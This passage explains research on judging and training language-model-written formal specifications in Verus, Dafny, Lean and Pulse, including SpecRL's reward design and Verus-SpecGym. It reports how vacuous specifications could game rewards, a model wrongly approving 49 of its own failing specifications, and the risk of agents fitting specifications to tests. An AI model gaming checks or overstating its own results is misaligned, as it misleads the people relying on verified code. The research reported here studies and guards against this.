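Lahiri designed his scores to evaluate the specifications that language models write, but they can also help train the models. Chen and colleagues wanted a model that could write proofs for Verus. GitHub had fewer than 500 Rust files with Verus proofs, too few to train on, so the team used language models to produce the training data.

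The researchers began with 45,395 small functions that had no specifications. GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 of them in the part of Rust that Verus supports, then drafted specifications from the code and its description. They scored each draft with Verus, using about three tests per function, and kept a specification if it accepted at least 80% of the expected outputs and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. They trained an open model, DeepSeekCoder, on the specifications that passed, had it write more, and filtered those in the same way. After two rounds, they had 19,017 specifications.

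The 60% threshold is deliberately lenient because these specifications are exercises in writing proofs. One that covers only part of what a function does is still useful, and a complete one may be too hard to prove early in training. But a nearly empty one is useless. If the specification of a binary search requires only that the returned position not be negative, Verus can prove it without hints and the model learns nothing from the proof.

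The researchers then ran a similar loop for the proofs themselves. They ran GPT-4o continuously for a month to produce the first thousand or so. They trained DeepSeekCoder on these and then on its own successful proofs, which brought the total to 9,706 verified functions. On 139 benchmark tasks written by people, the trained model found a valid proof on the first attempt 43% of the time. GPT-4o did so 12% of the time with the same basic prompt and 26% with a long prompt full of advice.

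To measure the filter's effect, Chen and colleagues repeated the last round of training but chose the specifications for the newest proofs at random. The success rate fell to 30%, below the 42% the model had reached before that round, so the unfiltered data made the model worse. Nearly all of the loss was on 38 tasks from a program-verification contest, and the rate didn't change on the 78 tasks from MBPP-DFY. Because the random specifications could fail either the completeness or the correctness threshold, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the filter's benefit.

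### Rewarding a model for rejecting wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues made the share of rejected outputs part of the training signal in SpecRL, their reinforcement learning system. The model receives a Dafny program without its annotations and must write the specification and any hints that the verifier needs. It writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

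SpecRL builds its own tests. A language model suggests inputs, the program runs on them to get the right outputs, and a language model suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. If a method should return the largest element of `[3,1,4,1,5]`, the wrong outputs include 3 (another element), 14 (the sum) and 100. A postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. The researchers produced 58,256 such tests for about $250.

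A model's answer earns 0.05 if it contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the program compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. The remaining 0.50 depends on the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects, so a verified specification that rejects 6 out of 10 earns 0.80. Vacuous specifications earn nothing. Without that rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify.

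Huang and colleagues compared this with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives the last 0.50 only if Dafny proves that the new specification implies a reference one. The reference can itself be weak. For example, one Dafny method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. Its reference specification requires the item to be in the list if the result is true, but doesn't restrict when the result can be false. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward added a single requirement, that the result be true if the first item matches. The resulting specification earned the full reward but rejected only 5 of 8 wrong outputs. SpecRL's model wrote an "if and only if" condition covering the whole list, which rejected all 8.

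The main comparison used 232 programs that the models had not trained on. With eight attempts per program, SpecRL raised the share that the largest model could verify from 11.2% to 16.8%, and its completeness score from 21.4% to 27.0%. The abstract reports these as relative gains of about 50% and 26%. The all-or-nothing reward raised the verified share to 14.2% but lowered completeness to 20.0%, which supports Lahiri's preference for a fractional score. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 verified more programs (22.8%) and had about the same completeness (26.3%).

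On a smaller model, the researchers also tried removing the reward for verification. Completeness at the first attempt rose from 22% to 29%, but fewer of the model's programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A specification that no code can meet, such as the postcondition `false`, may reject every wrong output.

However, SpecRL treats the program's output as correct. If the code has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behavior can earn the full reward, while one that follows the user's request fails to verify. The training therefore teaches a model to describe existing code precisely rather than to formalize what a user wants.

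### Tests from programming contests

*Verus-SpecGym* starts from the request instead. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid, the rival program's output becomes a test for the postcondition, so the wrong outputs are mistakes that real programs made. The postcondition should accept the outputs that the site's checker accepts and reject the rest.

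Unlike Lahiri's formulas, these tests also cover the precondition. The paper illustrates this with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0, or returning −1 if the number isn't there. The precondition and the postcondition can each be too strict or too loose.

| Fault | What the specification says | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | every element is larger than the one before | rejects the valid array `[10,20,20,20,30]` |
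| Precondition too loose | the array has the stated length | accepts the unsorted array `[3,2,3]` |
| Postcondition too strict | the result is a position in the array | rejects −1 in a search for 24 |
| Postcondition too loose | the number occurs at the returned position | accepts 3 in a search for 20, which first occurs at 1 |

Each problem has an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect outputs. A specification has to pass every test. The agents could run the verifier and revise their drafts, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 51%. Three open models each solved between 22% and 26%, and many of their specifications didn't compile. These agents date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

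Without the tests of what a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77%. On almost one problem in five, its specification accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted something invalid or wrong. One faulty specification allowed pairs of numbers with a common factor where the problem forbade them. Other specifications left out a condition that the input is guaranteed to meet, which can make correct code impossible to verify because the proof can't rely on that condition. Some rejected correct outputs. For one problem about overlapping intervals, Gemini wrote a postcondition so complicated that it excluded valid results, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

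Most of these failures don't seem to come from the difficulty of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have one correct output per input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, and marked as correct 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

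### Altered outputs that are also right

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* criticises mutation-based scoring because an altered output may be another right answer. Lahiri's tool alters outputs without checking that the results are wrong. Wrong outputs from hacks don't have this problem, because the site's checker has rejected them.

Its examples include a binary search that may return any position where the number occurs, so a search for 4 in `[1,4,4,6]` may return 1 or 2. Suppose the test gives 1 as the expected output, and Lahiri's tool alters it to 2, 5, 8, −3 and −6. A correct specification accepts 2 and rejects the other four, so its completeness is 0.8. A specification that wrongly requires the first position accepts 1 and rejects all five altered outputs, so it scores 1.0 and ranks above the correct one.

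The paper criticizes a stricter method that *Formalizing Requirements into Dafny Specifications with LLMs* (2025) built on Lahiri's. The stricter method requires a specification to reject every altered output, so a correct specification fails if even one altered output happens to be correct too.

The proposed remedy is to list all the right answers in an ordinary test:

```
var idx := BinarySearch(a, 4);
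assert idx == 1 || idx == 2;
```

Dafny verifies the call using only the specification, so it can prove this assertion only if the specification rules out every result except 1 and 2. This check needs no altered outputs and is close to the one in Lahiri's appendix, extended to allow several right answers. To catch a specification that is too strict, the researchers add an assertion that should fail, such as `assert idx == 1`. If Dafny proves it, the specification has excluded a right answer.

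The researchers compared the specifications that models wrote for their 110 programs with expert ones and found four that differed in meaning. Three had preconditions that allowed too many inputs. The fourth was for a linear search that could return any matching position, but the specification required the first one because that is what the code returned. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added tests that should fail and gave it the results.

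The assertions can also catch ordering errors, which Lahiri's rule for arrays misses. For a task that keeps only the odd numbers in a list, the 2025 method accepted a specification that allowed the numbers to be returned in any order, but the assertion showed that the specification was wrong.

This means more work for whoever writes the tests. If two arrays share ten elements and the result may be in any order, there are more than three million right answers. The test would have to state a condition instead of a list, and that condition is itself a small specification that someone has to get right. If Dafny can't prove the assertion, even a good specification fails the test, whereas a failed proof has the opposite effect in Lahiri's completeness score. Dafny often needs help with these proofs, such as a reminder that `a[1]` and `a[2]` are both 4, and 56% of the programs needed hints beyond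 loop invariants.

### Random testing in Lean

Proof is a bigger obstacle in Lean, a language and proof assistant, because automatic solvers can complete fewer of the proofs. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, tried Lahiri's approach in Lean and found that even simple proofs took a lot of work. They switched to property-based testing, in which a tool tries many random values to look for one that makes a statement false.

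For each test, their system checks that the precondition accepts the input, that the postcondition accepts the expected output, and that the postcondition accepts no other output. For the last check, it tries random outputs and then small changes to the expected one. It can drop or insert an array element, or change one in place. Changing one in place keeps the array's length the same, so it can expose a specification that constrains only the length.

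In one of their examples, a program checks whether an array could have come from rotating a sorted array. The draft postcondition required the array to have this property if the result is true. For `[1,2,3]` the correct result is true, but the tool found that the postcondition also accepts false, because it places no requirement on a false result. A program that always returned false would have met the specification.

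Feng and colleagues then tested the reference specifications in two published benchmarks for Lean, VERINA and CLEVER. Random testing on a laptop took less than a day and found 13 faults in VERINA, all within nine minutes, and 18 among CLEVER's 161 problems. One of the CLEVER faults was a bug in the code. The researchers also used Aristotle, an AI prover, to compare VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones. This took about eight hours and helped raise VERINA's total to 16 faults among 189 specifications. Of the 34 faults across both benchmarks, 28 were postconditions that were too weak. The benchmarks' creators have acknowledged 33 of the 34.

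Random testing can't show that a specification is right, because it may miss a counterexample. Claims that something exists are especially hard to test. For example, to refute the claim that an array contains a negative number, the tool has to check every position. It can do this when it can work out a limit, such as the array's length, but not when the range is unbounded. The third check also assumes that each input has only one right output, so it would wrongly flag the binary search that may return either position.

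Specifications that are too strict can also go undetected. Of the 188 specifications that the system wrote for VERINA's problems, three were wrong in edge cases that their tests didn't cover. Random testing did catch two faulty ones that a language model had approved.

These results don't show that random testing is better than proof for Dafny. Feng and colleagues describe Lahiri's method as effective there, since Dafny's solver handles many more of the proofs automatically.

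### Lahiri's later position

In his March 2026 article *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri still recommends the two scores but gives them a more limited role. He writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", meaning that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, and tests only stand in for the user's judgement. A few tests may not reveal that a specification rejects valid behaviour. Altered outputs also need to resemble natural mistakes. He acknowledges that verifiers still struggle with recursive definitions, as they did in the 2024 trial.

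Lahiri therefore wants to combine several kinds of evidence, including tests, altered outputs, and whether the code, its comments and its specification agree. Where these leave a doubt, he would ask the user a well-chosen question. TiCoder, an earlier system he helped build, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. A "no" rules out the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

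A month later, Swamy and Lahiri described another source of evidence in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*. AI agents had already written verified versions of 52 algorithms from a standard textbook in Pulse, a language built on F*. Agents then wrote a small test for each one. A test calls the verified code on a fixed input and proves, from the specification alone, what the result must be. For insertion sort, the specification requires the output to be sorted and to have the same elements as the input, so the test can prove that `[3,1,2]` must become `[1,2,3]`. As with the Dafny assertions, one proof rules out every wrong output for that input.

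The tests revealed notable gaps in 8 of the 52 specifications. One of these specifications was for a hash table, which stores keys in a fixed number of slots. Inserting a key returns true if it succeeds and false if the table is full. The specification described the table correctly after either result but didn't restrict when the result could be false, so code that always returned false and stored nothing would have satisfied it. The test created an empty table with three slots and inserted one key, but the agent couldn't prove that the insertion would succeed. After the agents strengthened the specification, the agent could prove it.

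The gap for Prim's algorithm was more serious. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a graph. The test used a triangle with edges of weight 1, 2 and 3, so the correct tree consists of the edges of weight 1 and 2. The specification constrained little more than the sizes of the output arrays and the values at the starting point, so it allowed outputs that weren't spanning trees. A separate theorem was supposed to supply the missing guarantee, but its precondition was too strong for the theorem to be used in the test. The agents needed several rounds to repair the specification and complete the proof.

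Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests for the other 44 algorithms and found them useful, but they warn that such small tests may have missed some gaps. They also consider the risk that an agent might fit a specification to its test, for example by describing insertion sort's behavior for lists of three elements only. They have not seen this happen, and the gaps they found came from specifications that were too weak. This is limited reassurance, because the agents wrote most of the code before the tests existed and could have fitted only the later repairs to them. As a safeguard, Swamy and Lahiri suggest having separate agents write the specifications and the tests, and hiding the tests from the agent that writes the proofs.
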